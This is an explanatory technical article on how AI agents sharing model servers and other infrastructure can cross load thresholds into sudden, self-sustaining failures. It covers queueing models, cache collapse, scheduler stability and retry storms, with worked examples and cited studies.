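# Nonlinear Threshold Effects When Many AI Agents Share Infrastructure

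## Why a test of one agent can miss a sudden failure

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions by itself, such as calling a language model, using a tool or placing an order. Agents usually share model servers, programming interfaces, roads or markets with many other agents, and this infrastructure has limited capacity. A threshold is a value of the load, the number of agents or the similarity between them beyond which a small increase sharply changes the behavior of the whole system. Queueing theory, traffic-flow theory and models of markets all describe thresholds, and in 2026 several research groups located some in systems of AI agents.

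Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Cache Pressure Becomes a Trap*, found a sudden failure on a real server. They replayed recorded agent sessions from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, against a language model running on two graphics processors. New sessions arrived at an average of 3.3 a minute, which the server handled easily. The researchers then raised the arrival rate for ten minutes. When they raised it by a third, the server returned to normal within twenty minutes. When they doubled it, the server never recovered, even though arrivals went back to 3.3 a minute. Over the next hour it finished 17 sessions in good time, compared with 138 in a run without the surge.

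Multiplying one agent's resource use by the number of agents can underestimate their combined load, so it may not show when a thousand of them will fail. Before the surge, this server was processing prompts at about a twelfth of its maximum rate. Doubling the arrivals should have raised that to a sixth, but it rose to roughly the maximum, because each agent needed more processing in a crowd than it would have alone. A model server keeps its earlier processing of each conversation in a cache, and when too many conversations are open, it has to discard some and process them again from the start.

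### Load, capacity and the number present

Load, written λ, is the work arriving per unit of time. Capacity, μ, is the most work the resource can complete in that time. Utilization is the ratio ρ = λ/μ, so a server that can complete 50 calls a second and receives 40 has a utilization of 0.8. Some calls need more work than others, so *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) uses abstract units of work. A capacity of 100 units a second covers 100 requests that take one unit each, or 50 that take two. Utilization can therefore rise if each request takes more work, even when the number of requests stays the same.

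Goodput, the rate of work completed in time to be useful, can collapse while a server stays busy. After the larger surge, Lu and colleagues' server still completed 80% as many calls as in the undisturbed run, but its goodput over the following hour was about 88% lower.

How new work arrives also matters. *Open Versus Closed* (Schroeder, Wierman and Harchol-Balter, 2006) distinguishes three cases. Under closed load, a fixed set of users each send a request, wait for the reply, think for a while and send another. Slow replies therefore delay the next requests, and the queue can never be longer than the number of users. Under open load, new work arrives regardless of delays, and the queue has no upper limit. Schroeder et al. found that, at equal utilization, the mean response time under open load can be ten or more times that under closed load. Under partly open load, new users keep arriving,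 but each makes a series of requests and waits for each reply before sending the next. AI agents on a model server create partly open load, because one agent's whole task, a session, consists of many calls with tool use between them, and new sessions start whether or not the old ones have finished.

The number of sessions present follows from Little's law, which states that the average number present equals the arrival rate times the average time spent. If 10 requests arrive every second and each stays 3 seconds, 30 are present on average. Little (2011), in *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary*, gives a short proof for a system that starts and ends the day empty. Let N customers arrive during a period T, and let A be the total time they all spend inside. The average number present is A/T, the arrival rate is N/T and the average stay is A/N, so

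A/T = (N/T) × (A/N).

It works because a customer in line counts toward the number present and, each minute, adds a minute to the total waiting time. Customers can be served in any order, and they need not arrive at a steady rate.

The law can't be used to predict how long a stay will be, but it shows how longer stays increase the number of sessions in progress. Lu and colleagues started their runs with 42 sessions in progress, which at 3.3 arrivals a minute means a stay of about 13 minutes. If slower calls doubled the stay, 84 sessions would be in progress at the same arrival rate.

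### Three kinds of threshold

Average waiting time barely changes with utilization (ρ) when utilization is low, but it rises very steeply as ρ approaches 1. A small increase in load can therefore make a system unusable. Above 1, waiting time has no steady value, because work arrives faster than it leaves and the queue grows for as long as that lasts. The system can also recover along the same curve when load falls. Huang and Liu (2026), in *Bursts That Outlast Themselves*, saw this happen on a model server whose cache they had switched off. They ran it at about 80% of its remaining capacity and added about 16 extra sessions over five minutes. The backlog rose to between 17 and 43 sessions and then shrank. By the end, two of the four runs were level with a matching run that had no burst, and the other two were still catching up.

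Load can also exceed capacity because capacity falls. OpenAI attributed an overload lasting about 105 minutes on 10 February 2026 to a group of model servers that had not regained full capacity after an earlier reallocation. The morning's traffic then exceeded the remaining capacity.

With the cache on, Huang and Liu's server had a different kind of curve, in which goodput plotted against load has two branches. The upper branch climbs with load until it ends at a cliff. The lower branch is far beneath it and extends to loads well below the one where the cliff occurs. Wherever both branches exist, the system's past determines which one it is on. Their figures largely explain why. The server could complete about 0.05 sessions a second with a working cache, but only about 0.013 when it had to process every conversation from scratch. At an arrival rate of 0.035, utilization is therefore 0.7 in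 one state and 2.7 in the other. Each state maintains itself through a feedback loop, a chain of effects that shrinks a disturbance (damping) or enlarges it (amplifying). When few sessions are present, all the conversations fit in the cache, so calls are quick and sessions leave before many others arrive. When there are too many to fit, calls slow down and sessions accumulate.

Engineers call the result a metastable failure, which persists after its trigger is gone, even at a load the system handled before. Such failures involve hysteresis, meaning that the system recovers at a lower load than the one at which it failed. Here, the backlog would shrink only if arrivals fell below about 0.013 per second.

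Huang and Liu ran 12 pairs of 90-minute trials to separate the effect of a burst from that of the ordinary load. Both runs in a pair had identical base arrivals, and one also received a five-minute burst. In nine pairs, only the run with the burst stayed degraded to the end, and the reverse never occurred. In two pairs both runs degraded, so random bunching of ordinary arrivals can sometimes have the same effect as a burst, and whether the server can sustain a given load is a matter of probability.

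Systems without AI agents fail this way too. Huang, Magnusson and colleagues examined 22 metastable failures at 11 organizations and found that such failures caused at least 4 of 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services in a decade. They also explain that operators run systems in the range with two branches because it costs less. A database that can answer 300 requests a second can support 3,000 if a cache answers nine out of ten. If the cache then fails, the database receives ten times as many requests as it can handle.

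The last kind of threshold depends on how a disturbance grows, and it can be crossed even when total load is low. Suppose each agent that makes some error leads, on average, a certain number of others to make it too. If that number is 0.5, one initial error leads to an average total of two, including the first. At 0.9 the total is ten, at 0.99 it is a hundred, and above 1 the error can spread until no agents are left to make it. The total stays low over most of the range below 1 and rises steeply near 1. On a crowded road, the disturbance is one driver briefly slowing down, and it grows when the density of cars exceeds a critical value.

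Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, simulated 1,000 agents that decided whether to share a political post after learning how many of their contacts had shared it. On a sparse network, with two contacts per agent on average, about 73% of the agents ended up sharing a post about gun rights when about 1.6% shared it at the start. For three other posts, the number of agents who ended up sharing rose only gradually as the researchers enlarged the starting group. The difference came from how agents reacted to a single contact's example. When one of three contacts had shared, an agent shared the gun-rights post with probability 0.82 and each of the others with probability at most 0.23.

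### What one agent alone cannot show

In Schroeder and colleagues' terms, a test of one agent is a closed system with one user. If the agent sends each call only after the last reply arrives, its calls never queue behind other calls. The response time it records lies on the flat left end of the first curve and can't be used to find where the curve bends.

A test of one agent stays on the upper branch of the two-branched curve. In Huang and Liu's experiments, a call in the middle of a session took about 0.15 seconds of prompt processing if the cache still held the conversation and about 2 seconds if it did not. An agent with the server to itself gets the shorter time. Repeating the test a thousand times, one agent after another, gives the same result, because the longer time appears only when several agents use the server at once.

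Improving individual components would not necessarily prevent a sudden failure. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) traces metastable failures to cycles among components that would each recover from a shock on their own. In its simulated example, a server completes 35 requests per time step, clients send 30, and a client resends any request still unanswered after four steps. The system recovers from a small surge, but a larger one leaves a backlog that grows without limit because the server spends its time on duplicates. Testing the client and server separately would reveal no fault in either, since it is reasonable for a client to resend unanswered requests and for a server to answer whatever comes in.

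A test of one agent also can't show disturbances spreading between agents or agents acting alike. Even a weak tendency to act alike can overload a shared server. If 1,000 agents each use a server a tenth of the time, an average of 100 will be calling it at once. If they act independently, the standard deviation of that number is about 9.5, and a server with room for 130 calls will rarely run short. But if their choices have a pairwise correlation φ of just 0.01, on a scale where 0 is independent and 1 is identical, the standard deviation rises to about 31 and the load will regularly reach 130 calls. Testing one agent would not reveal this difference, because each agent behaves the same in both cases when observed alone.

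The choices of real language models do seem to be correlated. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had four agents repeatedly choose whether to use a resource with room for two. Agents choosing by coin flip would overload it in 31.25% of rounds. Agents built on smaller models overloaded it in 53.8%, and agents built on larger ones in 72.5%. However, four agents is a small population, some of the excess may come from each agent choosing the resource more than half the time, and the runs with small and large models differed in other ways too. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) isolated the correlation more directly. They gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each response explained by the gap between price and true value. About half of the remaining variation was shared across models, so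 averaging over any number of such models would not remove it.

### The question in AI safety

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, brought the subject into AI safety. Hammond and colleagues object that developers build and test AI systems "in isolation", although the systems will soon interact. They list destabilizing dynamics among seven factors that can make groups of agents fail. They treat a group of agents as a non-linear dynamical system, in which small changes can have large effects, and consider how it might enter a feedback loop, cycle or turn chaotic, whereas game theorists usually study where a group will settle. Their best-known example of a feedback loop is the 2010 flash crash in US share prices. They also describe phase transitions, in which a small outside change, such as the arrival of new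 agents, abruptly alters the behavior of the whole group.

They acknowledged that their evidence for this was thin. Most earlier research had used simple learning algorithms in small, abstract games, and they knew of no chaotic dynamics in frontier AI systems. The measurements on model servers came 21 months later. By then the worry had a name. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) has an entry for the "agent-system evaluation gap", in which every agent passes its own evaluation but the system still fails.

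### What a one-agent test can supply

A one-agent test is still worth running, because it can supply the parameters of a population model. Huang and Liu write the number of sessions present as

N = λ · T · (Z + R),

where λ is the arrival rate of sessions, T the number of calls in a session, Z the average time between calls and R the average response time. This is Little's law again, with the stay broken into its parts. One agent is enough to estimate T and Z. R is the difficult one, since it depends on everybody else, and a model has to work it out from the cost of a call and the capacity of the server. Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, show how an engineer can do this for an ordinary computer service, combining queueing models, simulators and emulated services to predict when it is vulnerable.

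The same approach works for agents that influence one another, provided the tester varies the inputs that affect their decisions. Baumann and Starnini asked a single agent 200 times whether it would share a post, for each combination of post, number of contacts and number of contacts sharing. Using only the resulting probabilities and a standard theory of cascades, they predicted what the simulated population of 1,000 would do, including where it tipped. They note that close agreement was expected because their agents had no memory and decided only on what the prompt showed them. Measuring the probabilities left more room for error than predicting from them. An agent that saw 2 of its 10 contacts share a post shared it with a probability of at most 0.01, while one that saw 20 of 100 did so with a probability between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post. A tester who recorded only the fraction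 of contacts sharing would have treated these cases as the same and mispredicted the cascade.

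## How waiting time grows as a shared service fills up

Requests have to wait even at a service with capacity to spare, because they arrive unevenly. In the simplest queue, one server handles requests in order of arrival. Requests arrive at an average rate of λ and take an average of 1/μ each to serve. The chance that a request arrives in the next millisecond does not depend on when the last one arrived, and the chance that the current request finishes in that time does not depend on how long it has already taken.

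Let W be the average time a request spends in the system, including its own service, and L the average number of requests present. A new request finds L others ahead of it on average. Each of them needs another 1/μ, even the one in service, because its progress so far does not shorten what remains. The new request then needs 1/μ itself, so W = (L + 1)/μ. By Little's law, L = λW. Substituting this gives

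W = 1/(μ − λ).

The delay therefore depends on the spare capacity, μ − λ, and doubles whenever the spare capacity halves.

Suppose a service can complete 100 requests a second, and each agent sends one every 2 seconds on average without waiting for replies. A single agent gets its reply in about 10 milliseconds, nearly all of it service time. With 100 agents, the average reply takes 20 milliseconds, and with 180 it takes 100. Adding 18 more agents, a 10% increase, raises the average to 1 second. With 200 agents, the queue has no steady state.

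The delay also takes longer to build up near full capacity. If the queue starts empty, the delay approaches its average within seconds with 180 agents, but takes several minutes with 198. A one-minute test with 198 agents would record only about half the eventual delay.

*A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar bend on real servers. The study analyzed 6.12 billion requests to a platform that hosts thousands of models, and looked closely at the servers running one popular model. Above a certain number of tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, the 90th-percentile delay before a reply began rose sharply, especially for long prompts. The time to write the rest of the reply depended mainly on the reply's length.

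### Bursty arrivals

The mathematician John Kingman published an approximation in 1961 that also covers arrivals more or less regular than these:

wait ≈ ρ/(1 − ρ) × (variation of arrivals + variation of service)/2 × mean service time.

The wait excludes the time spent serving the request. Variation is the squared coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between arrivals, or of the service times, divided by their mean and then squared. It is 0 for perfectly regular arrivals and 1 for the random arrivals of the simplest queue. With 180 agents, utilization is 0.9 and the first factor is 9, so the wait is 9 × 1 × 10 = 90 milliseconds. Adding 10 milliseconds of service gives the 100 milliseconds calculated earlier.

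If the variation of arrivals is 9 instead of 1, the wait at the same utilization rises to 9 × 5 × 10 = 450 milliseconds. Requests vary this much if, for example, they arrive at regular intervals in batches of random size, averaging ten. To keep the wait at 90 milliseconds, the service could then accept only about 128 agents. Bursty arrivals don't change the load at which the queue grows without limit, but they make the service slow well below that load.

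*EAServe* (2026) reports this effect for a server running a model that reads images and text. With an average of two requests a second, the slowest 1% of replies took at least 6.7 seconds to begin when the variation in arrivals was 0.25, and at least 10.2 seconds when it was 1. The server completed 1.77 requests a second in both cases, so measuring throughput alone would not have revealed the difference.

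Production traffic is often burstier than random arrivals would be. *ServeGen* (2025) reports coefficients of variation above 1 over 20-minute windows and finds that no single statistical distribution fits every workload. Nixon and colleagues found values above 1 for most models on their platform, including heavily used ones. Busy periods also tended to follow other busy periods. Kingman's formula treats successive gaps between requests as independent, so it underestimates the wait when busy periods cluster.

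These figures cover all uses of language models, and the variation of 9 for agents is an illustration, not a measurement. *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture in LLM Serving* (2026) assumes a coefficient of 1.5 for agent task arrivals in its load tests. That is a variation of 2.25, which would raise the wait in the example to about 146 milliseconds. However, each task sends six requests, so the requests may be more bunched than the tasks.

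Merging requests from many independent agents smooths the traffic over short intervals, so the combined traffic can be less bursty than a single agent's. But users are not always independent. Nixon and colleagues show a case in which many users started calling a popular model at about the same time, possibly because they were related accounts or coordinated applications.

The length of agents' sessions is better documented, and it varies so much that the number of sessions is a poor guide to the load they create. *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed two weeks of traffic on a general-purpose agent platform with more than 10,000 graphics processors. Half of the 948,400 sessions contained at most two model calls, but one in a hundred contained about 250 or more. The largest 5% of sessions made 56% of all calls. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues,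 2026) logged 4,265 coding sessions by 43 developers. On average, an agent made 8.8 model calls and took 4.3 minutes to carry out a user's request. The median session had 15 calls that followed a tool result, while the longest 1% each had more than 1,100.

The amount of work per call also varies, which raises the term for service-time variability in Kingman's formula. The median prompt in Zheng and colleagues' data was 70,000 tokens long. With the median share of 98.1% cached, a prompt of that length leaves about 1,300 tokens to process. About 6% of calls had nothing cached, and a prompt of the same length would then leave all 70,000 tokens to process, about 50 times as many.

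### Agents that wait for replies

Under closed load, agents limit themselves. Suppose N agents each pause for Z seconds after a reply and then wait R seconds for the next one. Together they send N/(Z + R) requests a second. The service can't complete more than μ, so

R ≥ N/μ − Z.

With μ = 100 and Z = 2, this lower bound reaches the service time of 10 milliseconds at 201 agents. Beyond that, the delay grows by 10 milliseconds for each additional agent and reaches about 2 seconds at 400. The table compares this closed load with the open load calculated earlier. The closed-load figures are exact averages for random service times, so the delay in the table starts to rise somewhat before 201 agents.

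| Agents | Open load: average delay | Closed load: average delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 ms | 10 ms |
| 100 | 20 ms | 19 ms |
| 180 | 100 ms | 65 ms |
| 198 | 1 s | 108 ms |
| 200 | no steady state | 115 ms |
| 400 | no steady state | 2 s |

At 400 agents, the closed system still completes 100 requests a second, but each agent gets only one reply every 4 seconds. An agent using the system alone would get one about every 2 seconds.

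The number of agents needed to reach the bend depends heavily on how long each one pauses between requests. If agents paused for 0.1 seconds, eleven would be enough. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) cites traces in which the median gap between an agent's requests was near zero, compared with 2 to 5 seconds for people. But agents that depend on people can pause for much longer. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) covers three deployed applications in which sessions spent far more time idle than executing.

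Partly open load falls between these two cases. If 4.5 new sessions start every second and each makes 20 calls on average, with 2-second pauses between calls, the load is 90 calls a second. With random arrivals and service times, the average delay is 100 milliseconds, the same as under open load. Sessions that wait still make all their remaining calls, so waiting doesn't reduce the long-run load.

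Now suppose 5.5 sessions start every second, for a load of 110 calls a second. The service can finish only 5 sessions a second, so one extra session accumulates every two seconds. Each adds at most one call to the queue, and the delay rises by about 0.3 seconds a minute. Under open load at 110 requests a second, the delay would rise by 6 seconds a minute. Because sessions wait for replies, the failure is slower by a factor of 20, the number of calls in a session, but it still happens. The threshold is still reached when new sessions per second, multiplied by calls per session, equal the capacity.

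Measurements suggest that agents on model servers fit this description. In Zheng and colleagues' data, an agent typically sent its next call about a second after a reply. Even among calls that branched off from the same earlier call, only 0.2% of pairs ran at the same time. New work, however, followed people's working hours and automated schedules. On weekday nights, calls fell to about 18% of their daytime level. Automation started 36% of tasks, and most recurring tasks came from groups that typically repeated at least every half hour. Such schedules presumably keep starting tasks even when the server is slow.

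Once a session has started, the agent determines most of the load. *SMetric* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examined two clusters that served a commercial coding agent and found that agents sent most of the requests without a person's involvement. A change that made the agent use more calls per task could therefore push a server past its threshold without any increase in users.

### When more users reduce throughput

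So far, capacity has stayed the same however many agents are present. It can also shrink as they multiply, if they have to coordinate. *Scalability in Computing and Robotics* (2020) credits Gunther (1993) with the universal scalability law, which describes this case. *Getting in the Zone for Successful Scalability* (2008) gives it as

C(N) = N / (1 + α(N − 1) + βN(N − 1)),

where C(N) is the throughput with N users divided by the throughput with one. The contention coefficient, α, reflects work that users must do one at a time. The coherency coefficient, β, reflects the cost of keeping different copies of data consistent, which grows with the number of pairs of users.

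If both coefficients are zero, N users accomplish N times as much as one. With contention alone, throughput levels off at 1/α. With a coherency cost as well, it peaks and then falls. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by N leaves (1 − α)/N + βN in the denominator, plus a constant. This sum is smallest, and throughput therefore highest, at

N* = √((1 − α)/β).

For α = 0.02 and β = 0.0001, throughput peaks at 99 users, who together accomplish 25 times as much as one. That multiple falls to 22 with 200 users and to 16 with 400. Without the coherency delay (β = 0), 400 users would accomplish about 45 times as much as one.

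If new work keeps arriving, a falling throughput curve like this can cause a metastable failure. In the example, suppose work arrives at 20 times the rate at which one user could complete it. Throughput equals the arrival rate when about 37 users are present, and again at about 264. Between those numbers, the system completes work faster than it arrives, so the number of users falls back to about 37. But if a burst raises the number above about 264, work arrives faster than the system completes it, and the number keeps growing even after the burst ends.

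Whether AI agents face such a peak depends on what they share. *Getting in the Zone for Successful Scalability* classifies read-only queries as ideally scalable, tasks that need locks as limited by contention, and application data that several machines must keep consistent as limited by coherency. By that classification, agents that only read documents would hardly slow one another down, while agents that all edit the same records could pass a peak in throughput. However, engineers fit the law's curve to measured throughput, so a good fit doesn't establish the cause of a decline. Retries and lost caches can also reduce useful throughput as the number of agents grows.

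### Which schedulers can use the full capacity

A model server works in rounds, each processing a batch of tokens from many requests. It can read many tokens of a prompt in one round, but it writes only one token of each reply per round. In *Throughput-Optimal Scheduling Algorithms for LLM Inference and AI Agents*, Dai, Deng and colleagues (2025) found that a round took about 11 milliseconds plus 35 for every block of up to 128 tokens, for a model with 34 billion parameters on one graphics processor. A round with a single token therefore takes as long as one with 128, so the server's real capacity depends on how full the scheduler keeps the batches.

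The paper's main theorem gives the exact limit on throughput, which is the number of tokens in the largest permitted batch divided by the time that batch takes. On the server above, batches of 512 tokens allow about 3,340 tokens a second. If prompts and replies together require more than the limit, the backlog grows forever under any scheduler. If they require less, the system is stable under any "work-conserving" scheduler, which fills the batch whenever enough tokens are available. When the backlog is large, such a scheduler always runs full batches, which remove work faster than it arrives. The proof also requires that newer requests can't overtake an old one indefinitely.

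The schedulers Orca and Sarathi-Serve are work-conserving because they mix prompts and replies in one batch. FasterTransformer and the original version of vLLM do not mix them and can fail below full capacity. The original vLLM processes new prompts first, so a steady stream of short prompts can keep it running small batches while replies wait. FasterTransformer completes replies first, so new prompts wait while it runs nearly empty rounds. Both became unstable in an experiment with 14 requests a second. More recent versions of vLLM are work-conserving if the operator turns on a feature that splits long prompts across rounds.

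A service is stable if its backlog doesn't grow without limit, but its delays can still be long. The scheduler also affects the length of these delays. When Dai and colleagues replayed recorded coding requests at 1.2 per second, the median request took 12 times as long under FasterTransformer as under Sarathi-Serve.

The theorem extends to agents that make several calls. A single server remains stable up to full capacity with any mix of calls, even when agents return to it repeatedly. The same is true of several servers if work passes between them in only one direction, even when tasks split into parallel parts and rejoin.

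This guarantee can fail when jobs move between servers in both directions. Dai and colleagues simulated two servers, each at 90% of capacity. Product searches needed a short step on server 1 and then a long step on server 2, while customer complaints needed a short step on server 2 and then a long step on server 1. Both schedulers were work-conserving and gave priority to long steps, yet the backlog grew without limit.

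Giving priority to long steps makes the system unstable because each server's long steps cut off the other's supply of work. While server 2 is busy with its long steps, complaints can't get through their short step there, so server 1 runs out of long steps. The two servers therefore rarely work on long steps at the same time. But long steps contain about nine tenths of the tokens, so each server has to spend about 80% of its time on them, which is impossible unless the two often overlap. When the researchers gave priority to the short steps instead, the system was stable. Measuring either server's load would not have revealed the problem, since both had capacity to spare.

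A cap on the number of requests in a batch can also make a work-conserving scheduler unstable. In an example with a cap of 100 requests, Sarathi-Serve was stable with batches of up to 128 tokens but unstable with batches of up to 1,024, although by the main theorem larger batches should have raised capacity. With the larger batches, the scheduler processed prompts faster, so 100 requests were soon generating replies at once. These requests filled the batch but supplied only one token each, so each round processed only 100 tokens but took as long as a round of 128.

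Memory can be the tighter limit. Until its reply is complete, a request occupies memory for its prompt and for everything the model has written so far. Nie, Si and Zhou (2026), in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Stability Analysis of LLM Inference with KV Cache*, add up the memory that an average request occupies over all its rounds. Capacity, in requests per second, is the server's memory divided by the product of that total and the length of a round. Their predictions were typically within 10% of the results on real graphics processors. For a 1,000-token prompt, lengthening the reply from 500 to 1,000 tokens adds only a third to the number of tokens but multiplies the memory total by about 2.4, because the longer reply occupies more memory and takes more rounds to write. The server can then handle fewer than half as many requests per second.

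In both models, delay doesn't affect how often requests arrive. But if clients resend slow requests, delay adds to the load.

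## How retries keep an overloaded service down

Client software usually sets a time limit for each request and sends the request again if no reply arrives by then. Retrying helps when a single request gets lost, but when the whole service is slow, the repeated requests add to its load. Engineers call this a retry storm, and it can turn a delay of about a second into a failure that doesn't end by itself.

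Suppose a service can complete 300 requests a second and receives 280. It handles them in order of arrival, and each client waits one second for a response, retries once and then gives up. If the service freezes for 0.9 seconds, 252 requests pile up. None of them waits longer than 0.9 seconds, so no client retries, and the spare capacity of 20 requests a second clears the backlog in about 13 seconds.

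If the freeze lasts 1.1 seconds, the first clients time out before it ends and send their requests again. The queue then holds 336 requests, or 1.12 seconds of work, so clients that join it now will time out too. Each of them sends a second copy, and 560 requests a second arrive instead of 280. The service gets no signal that a client has given up, so it still processes the first copy and sends a reply that nobody is waiting for. The second copy waits even longer, and its reply is also too late, so goodput is zero even though the service is working at full capacity. After a minute, the queue holds nearly 16,000 requests, and a new one would wait 53 seconds.

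### The vulnerable range

Let r be the maximum number of retries. In the failed state, every attempt times out, so each request reaches the server 1 + r times and the load is λ(1 + r). The failure sustains itself if this exceeds the capacity μ. The normal state, in which nobody times out, only requires λ to be less than μ. Both states are therefore possible when

μ/(1 + r) < λ < μ.

In the example, r is 1 and the vulnerable range runs from 150 to 300 requests a second. If new requests keep arriving at 280 a second, ending the freeze doesn't help, because retries keep the total load at 560. The queue shrinks only if new requests fall below 150 a second, and just below that rate it shrinks slowly. At 140 new requests a second, the backlog from the first minute would take about 13 minutes to clear.

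With three retries instead of one, the range would start at 75. Huang and colleagues prove a more general version, which also covers failures that reduce capacity. They divide normal capacity by the largest factor by which load can grow, and again by the largest factor by which capacity can shrink. Below this load, no temporary disturbance can cause a lasting failure. No load is safe if clients retry without limit.

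This result depends on the server wasting work on abandoned requests. If it could drop them without doing any work, it would process only requests whose clients were still waiting. Each takes only about 3 milliseconds, so nearly all would finish in time. The server would complete up to 300 useful requests a second, more than the 280 that arrive, and the backlog would clear even though clients retried. If an abandoned attempt uses a fraction w of the work of a completed one, the failed state can persist only when λ(1 + r)w exceeds μ. With one retry, halving the wasted work would eliminate the range of arrival rates below μ at which the server can stay down.

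Avoiding the waste is harder on a model server, where a single call takes seconds. In *Cancellation Is Not Enough*, Zhang and Wang (2026) ran overload experiments on vLLM, a widely used model server, with three open models on one graphics processor. Calls with prompts of about 12,000 tokens arrived at 60% of capacity, except during a 107-second surge at 270%. Clients waited two minutes and retried up to three times, so by the formula any load above 25% of capacity was vulnerable. With retries off, the smallest model's service recovered eight to nine minutes after the surge. With retries on, clients received no reply to any call that arrived in the 12 minutes after the surge.

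The researchers then had vLLM abort each call as soon as its client disconnected. Clients now received replies to 12–38% of the calls that arrived after the surge, but normal service did not return in any run. vLLM's scheduling records suggest why. Clients gave up after two minutes and their calls then left the queue, so the queue came to hold about two minutes of work, and calls reached the front just before they timed out. vLLM typically started processing a retry less than half a second before the timeout, but a call took about 4.5 seconds even on a lightly loaded server. vLLM therefore aborted the call, and the client sent it to the back of the queue again. Calls that ended this way took up 79–85% of all prompt processing.

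vLLM counts a prompt's tokens only when the first word of the reply appears, so its counter missed between a third and half of the prompt processing during this failure. An operator relying on that counter could easily have thought the server was far less busy than it was.

### From the 1986 collapse to a field of research

The best-known early case happened in October 1986, when the data rate between Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California, Berkeley, a few hundred meters apart, fell from 32,000 bits a second to 40. Computers on the early internet sent a packet of data again if the receiver had not acknowledged it in time. As queues grew, the computers also sent new copies of packets that were only late, and the copies filled the links. Van Jacobson, who described the collapse in 1988, changed the sending software so that computers slowed down when packets went missing.

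Engineers at internet companies later saw similar failures and gave them many names, including death spirals and persistent congestion. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) called them all metastable failures and offered a common framework, based on years of experience with large systems. It left open how to design systems that resist metastable failures nobody has seen yet. Brooker (2021) welcomed the paper on his blog but thought it overstated its novelty, since people in control engineering, operations research and health care already knew such problems well.

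Huang and colleagues then looked for metastable failures in public incident reports. Retries sustained more than half of the failures they found. The outages most often lasted 4 to 10 hours, and one lasted more than three days. Operators had to reduce the load to end more than half of the failures. The reports often lack detail, so the researchers had to use their judgment about which failures were metastable.

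They also produced a retry storm on a real database, MongoDB, running on three servers. Clients sent about 6,200 requests a second, waited three seconds for each reply and retried up to four times. The researchers then briefly cut the processor time available to the main server:

| Cut in processor time | Duration | Requests per second before the cut | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 10 s | 6,200 | recovered |
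| 80% | 10 s | 6,200 | did not recover |
| 80% | 9 s | 6,200 | recovered |
| 80% | 10 s | 4,200 | recovered |

In the run that failed, clients ended up sending about 20,000 requests a second, of which about 600 succeeded. A slightly smaller or shorter disturbance would have done no lasting damage, so testing with a single disturbance is a poor way to tell how close a system is to failing. With four retries, the formula puts the start of the vulnerable range at a fifth of capacity. A larger disturbance might still have caused a collapse in the last run, so that run doesn't show that 4,200 requests a second is a safe load.

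### Where the formula is too pessimistic

*Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to predict which settings are vulnerable. Its model tracks how many requests are in the system and how many are waiting to be retried. For every combination of the two, it gives the probability of each possible next change. An engineer can plot the most likely direction of change at each combination as an arrow and look for a region where the arrows point away from an empty queue.

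In the main example, a server can complete 10 requests a second and receives 9.5. Clients wait 9 seconds before retrying, up to three times. The map shows that the queue tends to empty when few requests are present. Above about 65 requests, if enough are waiting for a retry, the queue and the number of retries tend to grow. A simulation agreed with the map. After arrivals rose to 20 a second for 200 seconds, the queue stayed full for the remaining 600 seconds.

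By the simple formula, this server would recover only if arrivals fell below 2.5 a second. In the simulation, it recovered when they were reduced to 8 a second, probably because the queue reached only about 100 requests, or ten seconds of work, so many clients still received a reply within their nine-second limit. The formula assumes that every attempt fails, so 2.5 is a worst case.

The same model has no metastable state without retries. Alvaro and colleagues proved that even with retries, a full queue eventually empties, so they treat a metastable failure as one that lasts far longer than the disturbance that caused it. The map takes milliseconds to compute, while a load test of a real service can take a day or more. To predict recovery times accurately, however, they first had to adjust the model to match short simulations of the service, and they still recommend checking its predictions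 by simulation.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues argue that the root cause is the order in which the server handles requests, not the growth in load. In their simulation of a server whose clients resend unanswered requests, new requests and retries share one queue, so new requests wait behind duplicates until they time out too. They propose a separate queue for retries, which the server would handle only after first attempts. The server could then always keep up with new requests and use its remaining capacity to clear the backlog. Clients that got answers in time would have no reason to retry.

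This account mostly refines the usual one, since in both, retries take server time away from requests that could still succeed. But it shows that an operator might end a retry storm without rejecting new requests. Zhang and Wang's experiments on a real server offer some support. Service recovered when they limited the number of calls inside vLLM and served the newest waiting call first, although the limit also kept many retries from reaching vLLM. Serving first attempts before retries also requires a way to tell them apart, which agents can make difficult.

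### Retries on top of retries

An agent's calls often pass through several layers of software that each retry on their own. OpenAI's Python library retries a failed call twice by default, for a total of three attempts. If the agent framework also makes three attempts, and the agent tries a failed step three times, one step can produce 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 calls. The vulnerable range would then start at a twenty-seventh of capacity, or about 11 requests a second for the service that completes 300.

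This is hard to notice in ordinary operation, because the extra layers matter only when nearly all attempts fail. If each attempt fails independently with probability p, the average number of attempts, up to a maximum of n, is (1 − pⁿ)/(1 − p). The table compares one layer (n = 3) with three (n = 27).

| Attempts that fail | Average attempts, one layer | Average attempts, three layers |
|---|---|---|
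| 5% | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 50% | 1.75 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 9.4 |
| 99% | 3.0 | 24 |
| 100% | 3 | 27 |

The first row is close to normal conditions. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) cites a survey by the monitoring company Datadog in which 5% of recorded model calls returned errors. At that rate, a team could add two layers of retries without noticing any change in load.

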